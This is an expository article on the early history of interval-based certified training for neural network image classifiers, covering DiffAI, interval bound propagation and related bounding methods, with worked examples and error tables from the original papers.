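# Origins of interval-based certified training: DiffAI, IBP and CROWN-IBP

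## Background: certified robustness and the interval rule

Certified training trains a neural network so that, for many individual inputs, it is possible to prove mathematically that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. It grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. Early defences were tested against the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks soon broke them. Wong and Kolter (2017) remarked in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that many of the defences submitted to one machine learning conference were broken before the review period ended.

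Three methods introduced between 2018 and 2020, DiffAI, interval bound propagation (IBP) and CROWN-IBP, use interval arithmetic for certified training. Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. This was an unlikely choice because interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, and most researchers were then trying to tighten their bounds.

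### Perturbations, margins and three kinds of error

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The attacker in this literature knows all the network's weights and may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. Common values of ε are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight brightness steps out of 255.

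The allowed inputs form a box around the original image. Mathematicians call it an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest coordinate. In their survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of this norm to an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, which had such an ε as its parameter. Researchers use the ball more for convenience than because it describes real attacks. Wong and Kolter note that it leaves out manufactured glasses that defeated face recognition software and simple rotations that defeated image classifiers.

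The margin $m_j = z_y - z_j$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $z_j$ is the logit of another class $j$, is positive exactly when the true class outscores class $j$. A network is robust at an image if every margin stays positive over the whole ball, so a positive lower bound on each margin over the ball proves robustness. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) recall in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, and known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Fast bounding methods are sound but incomplete, in the terms that Meng and colleagues take from program analysis: everything they prove is true, but they cannot prove everything that is true.

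Papers in this field report three error rates, and most of the arguments turn on the gaps between them.

- Standard error is the share of unaltered test images that the network misclassifies.
- PGD error is the share that it misclassifies under an attack by projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point of the ball, moves each pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the ball, and repeats. A better attack might succeed where this one fails, so PGD error is a lower bound on the true worst-case error.
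- Verified error is the share of test images that a named verifier does not prove robust. Some of those images may be robust all the same, so verified error is an upper bound on the true worst-case error.

Wong and Kolter reported standard, PGD and verified errors for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. With ordinary training, the standard error was 1.07% and the PGD error was 81.68%. Their verifier could not certify any test image, so the verified error was 100%. With their certified training, the standard error was 1.80%, the PGD error was 4.11% and the verified error was 5.82%. The true worst-case error of this second network is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves 171 for which neither the attack nor the proof succeeded.

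Both bounds depend on the amount of computation used as well as on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts. For verified error, they ran an exact mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver for up to ten minutes per image. If the solver timed out, they used a linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. A quick bound and an exact solver can therefore give different verified errors for the same network.

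### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average of a loss $L$, such as cross-entropy, over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the attacker's change, and (x, y) is an image with its label. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. But nobody can compute that maximum inside a training loop for a network of useful size, so every method replaces it with something that can be computed.

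In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues minimized the loss at the point where PGD ends up. They had some reason to trust this method, because when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which PGD, with 200 steps and ten starts, found no misclassification of an image of an "eight" at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found a change within the same radius that made the network classify it as a "two".

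An attacker can cause any loss that PGD finds, so that loss is never higher than the inner maximum. Adversarial training with PGD therefore minimises a lower bound on the inner maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that this is risky because a loose lower bound makes the objective too low, which can draw the optimiser toward weights where the attack fails but the network is still vulnerable. Minimising an upper bound is safer because looseness raises the objective, so the optimiser tends to move away from weights that make the bound loose.

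Certified training minimises such an upper bound. A small upper bound guarantees a small worst-case loss, but the weights with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues' claim that minimising the bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is minimised as well is therefore a little too strong. When the bound is loose, training also penalises the network for attacks that do not exist.

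To turn bounds on margins into a bound on the loss takes one more step, which Wong and Kolter proved for cross-entropy and similar losses. Collect the lower bounds on all margins in a vector $\underline{m}$, with a zero in the place of the true class. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) \;\le\; L(-\underline{m}, y)$$

where $f$ is the network. The inequality holds because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, and rises whenever a wrong logit gains on the true one. A training method therefore needs a way to compute $\underline{m}$ that is fast enough to repeat for every image at every step and that has usable gradients. The methods of this period differ mainly in how they do that.

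### Certified training before DiffAI

Two answers appeared around the turn of 2018. Wong and Kolter considered the set of all logit vectors that the attacker can reach from a given image. For a network with several layers, this set is non-convex. They enclosed it in a convex set, the convex outer polytope, by loosening the description of some of the ReLUs, the units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs may have either sign, need this. A region bounded by straight lines replaces the kinked graph of each one. A linear program then gives the smallest margin over the polytope.

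Solving a linear program for each wrong class of each image would be far too slow, so Wong and Kolter turned to the dual problem, a maximisation in which every feasible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The dual has the form of a network run backwards, much like the backward pass that computes gradients in training. They fixed the dual's free variables in advance, so they could compute a bound in a single backward pass without a solver.

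Most of the computation went into finding limits on the input of every ReLU, which the relaxation requires. They computed these limits layer by layer with the same dual technique, using one pass for each input coordinate and one more for each unstable neuron. Their MNIST network, which had two small convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, trained for about five hours and needed between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. They called the computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

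Raghunathan and colleagues instead bounded the steepness of the margin. For a linear classifier the calculation is exact, because a change of at most ε per pixel moves the difference between two scores by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. In a network the steepness varies from point to point, so they took its largest value anywhere in the ball, and bounded that by letting the slope of each hidden unit be any number between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. The resulting quadratic problem resembles MAXCUT, a well-known hard problem about dividing a graph in two. They relaxed it into a semidefinite program (a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix), as others had done for MAXCUT.

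This program depends only on the weights, not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes works for the whole data set. Training uses the program's dual, which requires only the largest eigenvalue of one matrix per pair. The method worked for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, which had 500 units in the experiments. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it reached a standard error of 4.2% and a verified error of 35%, far higher than the 5.82% verified error of Wong and Kolter's convolutional network.

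Raghunathan and colleagues thought that most of their shortfall came from the small size of their network rather than a loose bound. They trained a second network of the same shape adversarially against PGD, and its error under PGD was 11%, not much better than the 16% of their certified network. Mądry and colleagues had already found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images. If both groups were right, the slowness of computing a tight bound was a bigger drawback than it seemed, because a method that is too slow for large networks gives up the capacity that robustness needs.

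Raghunathan and colleagues' network had a verified error of 35% under the semidefinite bound but 99% under the linear-programming bound. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same shape for comparison, and it had 26% under their own bound but 93% under the semidefinite one. Each network was nearly unverifiable by the method not used to train it, although PGD attacks produced much lower error on both. The tightness of a bound therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and a poor result on networks trained in other ways is weak evidence of how well the bound would work as a training objective. Researchers at the time usually responded to loose bounds by looking for tighter relaxations. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the semidefinite approach to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained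 meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without using it.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, aimed to reduce the computation required. They too used a dual problem, with a multiplier for each neuron. In their version any multipliers give a valid bound, though poor ones make it looser, so they trained a second network, the verifier, to predict good multipliers for each image while the first network learned to classify. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 this gave a verified error of 4.44% after 20 minutes of training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 it gave 73.33%, which they believed to be the first non-trivial verified result on that data set. The CIFAR-10 network's error on unperturbed images was 51.36%, against 26.27% for the same architecture under ordinary training.

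One of their comparisons matters more in hindsight than it did then. As the simplest possible verifier they set all multipliers to zero, and this "constant" verifier is equivalent to plain interval arithmetic. They trained networks with it and with two learned verifiers, the "direct" one, which treats each layer separately, and the "backward-forward" one, which also passes information between layers. The verified errors, read straight off each verifier's own bound, were these:

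| Data set and radius | Constant (interval) | Direct | Backward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

Dvijotham and colleagues noted without further comment that the constant verifier did worst, "as expected". But it trailed the best learned verifier by only 0.56 points on MNIST and 1.42 on CIFAR-10, and its 5.00% on MNIST was already below Wong and Kolter's 5.82% with a comparable architecture. The interval bound was clearly behind only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

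It was reasonable to expect a tighter bound to yield a better network, because a bound that overstates the attacker's power makes training use capacity defending against attacks that cannot occur. Gowal and colleagues later wrote that earlier results seemed to show verified accuracy could improve only through more computationally intensive verification.

Interval arithmetic had meanwhile been applied to networks that were already trained. In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues borrowed abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis that proves facts about software by computing with whole sets of values at a time. Their analyser passed a simple shape containing all allowed inputs through the network, without changing its weights, and checked whether everything in the final shape had the right label. It handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. The simplest shape was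 the box, which amounts to interval arithmetic. The analyser proved substantially more properties with zonotopes, which keep track of some of the dependence between neurons. Gehr and colleagues also ran it on networks from several existing defences and found large differences in how much it could prove about them.

### The interval rule

Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. At the input, these are the pixel value minus ε and plus ε. Each layer then turns the limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs.

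An affine layer, $Wx + b$, covers both fully connected and convolutional layers. For these it is convenient to describe a box by its centre $c = (l+u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$. The new centre and radius are

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. The centre passes through the layer as any input would. The rule for the radius follows from the worst case: input $j$ can be off-centre by at most $r_j$, which moves output $i$ by at most $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and nothing prevents all the inputs in the box from pushing the same way. For one affine layer and one output neuron the limits are exact.

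A monotone activation such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid preserves order, so the interval's new ends are $l' = \sigma(l)$ and $u' = \sigma(u)$. After the last layer, the lower limit of the true class's logit minus the upper limit of another class's logit is a lower bound on the margin between them.

Calculating the bounds directly from the endpoints takes four matrix multiplications per affine layer, because it treats positive and negative weights separately. The centre-and-radius form takes two, a saving Dvijotham and colleagues described in an appendix. The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, however many neurons are unstable. Standard software can differentiate the calculation because it consists of multiplications, absolute values and activations.

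The interval rule gives loose limits because a box does not record how its neurons depend on one another. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is zero, but the rule treats the two occurrences as unrelated and returns everything from −1 to 1. The same thing happens throughout a network, because the neurons in a layer all depend on the same inputs. Weights of opposite sign both add to the radius, even though their effects on the true output would cancel. The rule then carries this extra width into the next layer as if it were real uncertainty, and in a deep network with ordinary weights the limits soon become too wide to prove anything.

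### A small example

A network with two inputs illustrates the rule. The input is x = (0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.2, so x₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and applying a ReLU to each gives h₁ and h₂. The logit of the true class is 2·h₁ and the logit of the only other class is h₁ + h₂. On the unaltered input the logits are 1.6 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.6.

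The centre (0.5, 0.3) maps to (0.8, 0.2). Both radii become 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the radius depends on the absolute values of the weights and the minus sign in z₂ has no effect. So z₁ lies in [0.4, 1.2] and z₂ in [−0.2, 0.6]. The first neuron is stable, so the ReLU leaves its interval unchanged. The second is unstable, and the ReLU cuts its interval to [0, 0.6]. The true class's logit then lies in [0.8, 2.4] and the other class's in [0.4, 1.8], so the interval lower bound on the margin is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a successful attack.

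No allowed perturbation can make the margin negative. The margin is 2·h₁ − (h₁ + h₂) = h₁ − h₂. When x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₂, which is at least 0.2. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is always above 0.6. The true minimum is 0.2, and the attacker reaches it by lowering x₂ to 0.1. A gradient attack starting from the unaltered input would move directly to this minimum, because 2·x₂ decreases only when x₂ does.

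The interval bound is 1.2 too low, for two reasons. It uses h₁ = 0.4 in the true logit and h₁ = 1.2 in the other, even though h₁ is the same neuron in both. It also allows h₁ to be at its minimum while h₂ is at its maximum. Having z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 0.6 at the same time would require x₂ = −0.1, which is well outside the ball. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the attacker can reach form a tilted square that covers half of the box.

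The cross-entropy loss is 0.44 on the unaltered input and 0.60 at the true worst case, but the interval bound on it is 1.31. Adversarial training would minimize the 0.60, because in a network this small the attack finds the exact worst case. Training on the interval bound would minimize the 1.31, and would keep changing the weights to rule out an attack that does not exist. On a test set, this input would count toward the verified error under the interval verifier but not toward the PGD error.

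## DiffAI: training through an abstract interpreter

Gehr and colleagues' analyser measured how much of a trained network's robustness was provable, without changing the weights. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, which made the same kind of analysis part of training. DiffAI runs an abstract interpreter on each training image, obtains an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the image can cause, and differentiates that bound with respect to the weights. Mirman and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied automatic differentiation to an abstract interpreter.

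Networks trained against attacks resisted them well in experiments, but verifiers could prove little about them. Mirman and colleagues compared this to software, where not every correct program can be proved correct. Programmers who need a proof write code that a prover can handle. Similarly, DiffAI uses gradient descent to find weights that a verifier can handle.

### Shapes that stand for sets

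Abstract interpretation replaces a set of values that is too large to enumerate with a simple shape that contains all of it. An abstract domain is a family of such shapes, for example all boxes. The abstraction function α turns a set of points into a shape that encloses it. The concretization function γ goes the other way, from the few numbers that describe a shape to the set of all points inside it. An abstract transformer for a function $f$ is a rule $f^\#$ that turns one shape into another, and it is sound if

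$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)) \quad \text{for every shape } a.$$

The new shape contains every output that $f$ can produce from a point in the old one. It may also contain other points, and the fewer of these it contains, the more precise the transformer is.

Gehr and colleagues illustrated the definitions with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The task is to prove that the first output never falls below −2, which is true because its values at the four points are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the points has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. The interval rule then puts the first output between −3 and 3, so the proof fails.

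They also enclosed the points in a zonotope, a shape in which several coordinates can share the same source of uncertainty:

$$(1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2,\;\; 2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3), \qquad e_1, e_2, e_3 \in [-1, 1].$$

Substituting these expressions into 2x₁ − x₂ gives 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which lies between −2 and 2, so the proof succeeds. The term e₁ appears in both coordinates, so half of its effect cancels in the subtraction, but the interval rule can't use this cancellation. Both analyses are sound, but only the zonotope analysis is precise enough to prove this property.

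### From sound steps to a bound on the loss

Sound transformers compose. If $f^\#$ is sound for $f$ and $g^\#$ is sound for $g$, then applying one after the other is sound for the combined function:

$$g(f(\gamma(a))) \subseteq g(\gamma(f^\#(a))) \subseteq \gamma(g^\#(f^\#(a))).$$

The first inclusion uses the soundness of $f^\#$, and the second uses the soundness of $g^\#$. A network of any depth is a composition of simple operations, so a sound rule for each kind of operation gives a sound analysis of the whole network.

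Mirman and colleagues extended the chain at both ends. At the start, they enclosed the ball of allowed inputs in a shape, ball(x). At the end, they treated the loss as one more operation with its own transformer $L^\#$, and added a function mx that returns an upper bound on the numbers in the final shape. The result, which they called the abstract error, is

$$\mathrm{AbsErr}(x) = \mathrm{mx}\big(L^\#(f^\#(\mathrm{ball}(x)))\big).$$

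They prove that the abstract error at x is at least as large as the true loss at every point of the ball around x. The proof follows the chain from left to right. An allowed input lies in the first shape, so the network's output on it lies in the second. The loss on that output therefore lies in the third shape, and mx returns a number at least that large.

This argument needs no duality, no convexity and no solver, unlike the methods of Wong and Kolter and of Raghunathan and colleagues. To support a new type of layer, a researcher only has to write one sound rule for it. The theorem stays the same when the domain changes. But it does not limit how far the abstract error can exceed the true worst case, which depends entirely on the domain and the weights.

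The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but a graphics processor rounds every result, so a proof that holds by a very small margin could in principle be wrong. Mirman and colleagues listed soundness under floating-point rounding as ongoing work. Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which Mirman co-wrote, presented a verifier called DeepZ that is sound under rounding. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the ends outward.

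### Boxes and zonotopes

DiffAI's Box domain is the interval rule from the previous section, written in centre-and-radius form. It represents the ℓ∞ ball exactly but loses precision at affine layers because it takes the absolute values of the weights.

A zonotope in $p$ dimensions consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $E$ with one column for each error term:

$$\gamma(c, E) = \{\, c + E e : e \in [-1, 1]^k \,\}.$$

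A zonotope also represents the ball exactly, with one error term per pixel. An affine layer $Wx + b$ sends the centre to $Wc + b$ and the matrix to $WE$. This step is exact because an affine image of a zonotope is a zonotope. It takes no absolute values, so weights of opposite sign can cancel. Absolute values are needed only to compute the range of a single neuron, which is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of $E$.

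In the example network, where x = (0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.2, the first layer gives

- z₁ = 0.8 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂
- z₂ = 0.2 + 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂

The ranges are [0.4, 1.2] and [−0.2, 0.6], the same as under the interval rule. But the two expressions also describe which pairs of values can occur together. They exclude the pair z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 0.6, a combination that was one reason the interval bound on the margin was so low.

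A zonotope analysis of a ReLU network loses precision only at unstable neurons, where the true set of outputs has a bend, so no zonotope can match the set exactly.

### Why the classical ReLU rule did not suit training

Gehr and colleagues had handled the bend with two standard operations of abstract interpretation. A meet encloses the intersection of a shape with a condition, and a join encloses the union of two shapes. Their analyser processed the neurons in a layer one at a time. For each neuron, it intersected the current zonotope with the half-space where the neuron's input is non-negative, and separately with the half-space where it is negative. It left the first piece unchanged, set the neuron to zero throughout the second, and joined the two into one zonotope.

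Both operations lose precision. Cutting a zonotope with a plane usually leaves something that is not a zonotope, so the meet has to return a larger shape. In Gehr and colleagues' worked example, the final zonotope still contained points where a ReLU's output was negative, so the analyser could not prove that this output was at least zero, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

Zonotopes are also harder to join than boxes because two boxes always have a single smallest box around them. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, explain that their zonotope domain has only minimal upper bounds, not least ones. There can be several enclosing shapes that can't be shrunk and don't fit inside one another, so an algorithm has to choose among them. Singh and colleagues later described the join-based rule as imprecise and computationally demanding,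 and in their comparison on a small MNIST network, AI2 was much slower and less precise than DeepZ.

These drawbacks are tolerable when an analyser runs once on a finished network, but training repeats the analysis for every image in every pass over the data. The hardware used for training is fast only when it does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, so a rule that processes neurons one by one, changing the whole shape each time, wastes most of the hardware's capacity. Training also needs a useful gradient, and a procedure that picks one of several candidate shapes can switch its choice after a tiny change in the weights. Mirman and colleagues therefore required abstract transformers that run in parallel and work well with stochastic gradient descent.

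### Point-wise rules for the ReLU

DiffAI solves this by treating each neuron separately. A point-wise rule uses only the neuron's own range [l, u] and rewrites only that neuron's expression, so it can process all the neurons in a layer at the same time, with a few additions and multiplications each. DiffAI has four such rules for an unstable neuron with input expression z.

- zBox discards the expression and keeps only the range of the output, which is [0, u]. The new expression is u/2 + (u/2)·e, where e is a fresh error term that no other neuron shares.
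- zDiag keeps the expression and adds a possible error. The difference between ReLU(z) and z is zero for positive z and never exceeds |l| for negative z, so the new expression is z + |l|/2 + (|l|/2)·e.
- zSwitch chooses between zBox and zDiag for each neuron, using an estimate of the volume that each would add.
- zSmooth takes a weighted average of zBox and zDiag, with weights that depend on the same kind of estimate.

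The average is sound because the true output satisfies both descriptions and therefore any weighted average of them. zSmooth avoids the abrupt change that zSwitch makes when the preferred rule for a neuron changes.

Singh and colleagues' analysis of DeepZ shows when each rule is better. They enclosed the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. With λ = 0 the parallelogram is zBox, with area u(u − l), and with λ = 1 it is zDiag, with area −l(u − l). zBox therefore has the smaller area when most of the range lies below zero, and zDiag when most of it lies above. The area is smallest at λ = u/(u − l), which is between 0 and 1. DeepZ uses that slope for every unstable neuron, and its rule is as easy to run in parallel as those in DiffAI. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a 2026 paper, still builds on zonotopes and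 a ReLU rule of this family.

### The example network again

In the example network, z₁ is stable, so h₁ = z₁. The range of z₂ is [−0.2, 0.6], mostly above zero, so zSwitch chooses zDiag:

h₂ = z₂ + 0.1 + 0.1e₃ = 0.3 + 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂ + 0.1e₃

The logit of the true class is 2·h₁ = 1.6 + 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂, and the other logit is h₁ + h₂ = 1.1 + 0.4e₁ + 0.1e₃. Subtracting the second from the first gives the margin, 0.5 + 0.4e₂ − 0.1e₃, which is at least 0.0. The interval rule gave a lower bound of −1.0, and the true minimum is 0.2.

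Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the logits before taking ranges. The attacker's change to the first input, e₁, shifts both logits equally, so it cancels in the margin. Taking the range of each logit first and then subtracting would give 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, hardly better than the interval rule.

The other point-wise rules give different bounds on the same margin:

| Method | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
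|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 0.6] | −1.0 |
| Zonotope with zBox | [0, 0.6] | −0.2 |
| Zonotope with zDiag (the choice of zSwitch) | [−0.2, 0.8] | 0.0 |
| Zonotope with DeepZ's minimal-area rule | [−0.15, 0.6] | 0.1 |
| Exact | [0, 0.6] | 0.2 |

Only DeepZ's rule proves this input robust, because a bound of exactly zero allows a tie. The table also shows that zDiag gives h₂ a wider range than the plain interval rule does, and that this range includes negative values. However, zDiag keeps the connection between h₂ and the inputs, which helps when later layers combine h₂ with other neurons. If the margin depended on h₂ alone, the interval rule would give the better bound. A zonotope with these rules is therefore usually, but not always, tighter than a box.

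### The hybrid zonotope

Each of the four rules adds an error term for each unstable neuron, so the matrix $E$ gains columns at every layer. A large network can have tens of thousands of unstable neurons, and every column has to pass through all the remaining layers. Singh and colleagues measured an average of 133 seconds per image for DeepZ, which also adds one term per unstable neuron, on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. At that speed, one pass over 60,000 training images would take about three months. A GPU would be faster than their 14-core CPU, but the number of columns would still grow.

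Mirman and colleagues limited the growth with the hybrid zonotope, which adds a box to a zonotope:

$$\gamma(c, b, E) = \{\, c + \mathrm{diag}(b)\,\beta + E e : \beta \in [-1,1]^p,\; e \in [-1,1]^k \,\}.$$

The vector $b$ has one radius for each neuron, and diag(b) is the matrix with those radii on its diagonal. The number of error terms $k$ stays fixed at the number of pixels, which is 784 on MNIST. hSwitch and hSmooth work like zSwitch and zSmooth, except that they add the new error to the neuron's radius in $b$ instead of giving it its own column. An affine layer multiplies $E$ by $W$ and $b$ by $|W|$.

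The hybrid therefore tracks the attacker's changes to the pixels as a zonotope does, and the errors introduced by ReLUs as a box does. If two neurons in a later layer both depend on h₂, the hybrid treats the ReLU error of h₂ as two unrelated errors from that layer on. This does not loosen the bound in the example network, because the error of h₂ enters only one of the two logits, so hSwitch gives the same bound of 0.0 as zSwitch.

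Goubault and Putot introduced the construction for program analysis in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008). *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) uses the name "hybrid zonotope" for something else, a union of many constrained zonotopes. This union can represent a ReLU network exactly, but so far the method works only for small networks.

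### The training loss

For training, Mirman and colleagues measured the worst case by the largest amount by which a wrong logit can exceed the true one. The abstract interpreter supplies an upper bound on it, which is the same as the lowest of the margin bounds with its sign reversed. The full loss for an image is

$$L(f(x), y) + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\max_{j \ne y} (-\underline{m}_j)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(t) = \log(1 + e^t),$$

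where $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image and $\underline{m}_j$ is the lower bound on the margin over class $j$.

The bound inside the softplus becomes negative once the analyser has proved the image robust, and it has no lower limit. Without the softplus, gradient descent could keep reducing the total loss by widening margins on images already proved robust. The softplus flattens toward zero, so these images gradually contribute less to the gradient, and images without a proof dominate it. The softplus also preserves the guarantee because it is increasing, so applying it to an upper bound on the worst case gives an upper bound on the softplus of the worst case.

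In the example network, Box gives softplus(1.0) = 1.31. Because there are only two classes, this equals the interval bound on the cross-entropy from the previous section. The total loss is 0.44 + 0.1 × 1.31, or about 0.57. With zSwitch it is 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.51.

Both totals are below 0.60, the true worst-case cross-entropy for this input. Because of the 0.1 weight, the sum is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, although the unweighted softplus term is an upper bound on a worst-case loss. The weight also sets how strongly training favors robustness. With Box, the gradient of the ordinary term with respect to the ordinary margin is about five times as large in this example as the gradient of the robust term with respect to the margin bound. That ratio changes during training, because the ordinary term shrinks once the network classifies the unaltered image confidently,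 while the robust term stays large until a proof succeeds.

The region in the theorem need not be a ball around an image. Mirman and colleagues also trained on line segments, which a zonotope represents exactly with a single error term. A box represents a segment poorly, because the smallest box around a segment between two images contains every image whose pixels each lie between the corresponding pixels of the two. Mirman and colleagues presented such training as a general way to train networks on regions instead of isolated points.

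### How well the trained networks could be verified

The experiments covered four image data sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 among them. Mirman and colleagues evaluated each network on 500 test images. One of the largest, ConvSuper, is a convolutional network five layers deep. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mirman and colleagues compared three ways of training it, with hSwitch as the verifier:

| Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error (hSwitch) |
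|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 2.4% | 97.2% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 1.2% | 1.6% | 88.8% |
| DiffAI with Box | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Adversarial training made the network slightly harder to attack but barely easier to verify. Training with Box reduced the verified error from nearly 100% to 3.6% without raising the standard error. The 0.6-point difference in standard error between Box and ordinary training amounts to three of the 500 images, so it is no evidence that DiffAI improves accuracy. A claim of improved accuracy appears in an early abstract in the ICML programme but not in the abstract in the published proceedings.

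The PGD column is weaker evidence than the other two. The attack took only five steps and fooled the ordinary network on 2.4% of images. At the same radius, Wong and Kolter's attack fooled their own, much smaller ordinary network on 81.68% of images. The networks differ, but a gap that large suggests that the five-step attack missed many adversarial examples. This hardly matters for the Box-trained network, because the verifier gives an upper limit on the error under any attack at that radius. The true worst-case error on those 500 images is between 2.8% and 3.6% for the Box-trained network, but could be anywhere from 2.4% to 97.2% for the ordinary one.

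The 3.6% was lower than any of the earlier verified errors on MNIST at this radius, including Wong and Kolter's 5.82% and Dvijotham and colleagues' 4.44%. But with 500 images, its standard error from sampling alone is about 0.8 points, so the lead over 4.44% could be due to chance. The networks also differed greatly in size. The figures still support the more modest conclusion that training on the loosest available bound could at least match methods that put much more effort into tight bounds.

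When Mirman and colleagues verified the same Box-trained network with two verifiers, the verified error was 11.8% with Box and 3.6% with hSwitch, or 59 and 18 of the 500 images. Training had therefore made the network robust on at least 41 images for which Box, the bound used in training, could not prove robustness. The networks that Raghunathan and colleagues compared had not carried over from one verifier to another in this way. Weights that suit the interval bound apparently also suit the hybrid zonotope, which makes sense because the two have the same structure and differ only in how much dependence they keep.

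This suggested using a fast domain for training and a precise one for certification, because certification computes a bound once per image, while training recomputes it for every image in every pass. Accordingly, the released code in the *DiffAI* repository on GitHub takes the training and test domains as separate settings, and the example in its instructions trains with Box and tests with zSwitch.

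Singh and colleagues applied DeepZ to several networks that they had trained with a system based on DiffAI. For the first 100 test images of each data set, they counted how often the verifier could prove that every point in the ball received the same label. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it succeeded for 97% of the images with ConvSuper and 95% with Skip, which joins two convolutional branches of different sizes. With ConvBig, a mid-sized network, the share fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, ConvBig reached 50% at ε = 0.006, a radius smaller than 2/255. The good results on MNIST at ε = 0.1 therefore did not carry over to larger radii or to colour photographs. These percentages may include misclassified images, so subtracting them from 100% does not necessarily give the verified error.

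The average time per image for ConvBig on MNIST also rose with the radius, from 5 seconds at 0.1 to 7 at 0.2 and 17 at 0.3. A larger ball makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an error term.

### Training time and network size

Mirman and colleagues timed one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set with ConvSuper, which has about 124,000 neurons and 16 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version. Ordinary training took 23 seconds, Box training 74 seconds and adversarial training with five-step PGD 149 seconds. Box training took a little over three times as long as ordinary training, roughly as expected, because each step computes the ordinary loss and an interval bound that takes as much computation as two forward passes. It took about half as long as PGD training, even though only Box training aims at a provable guarantee.

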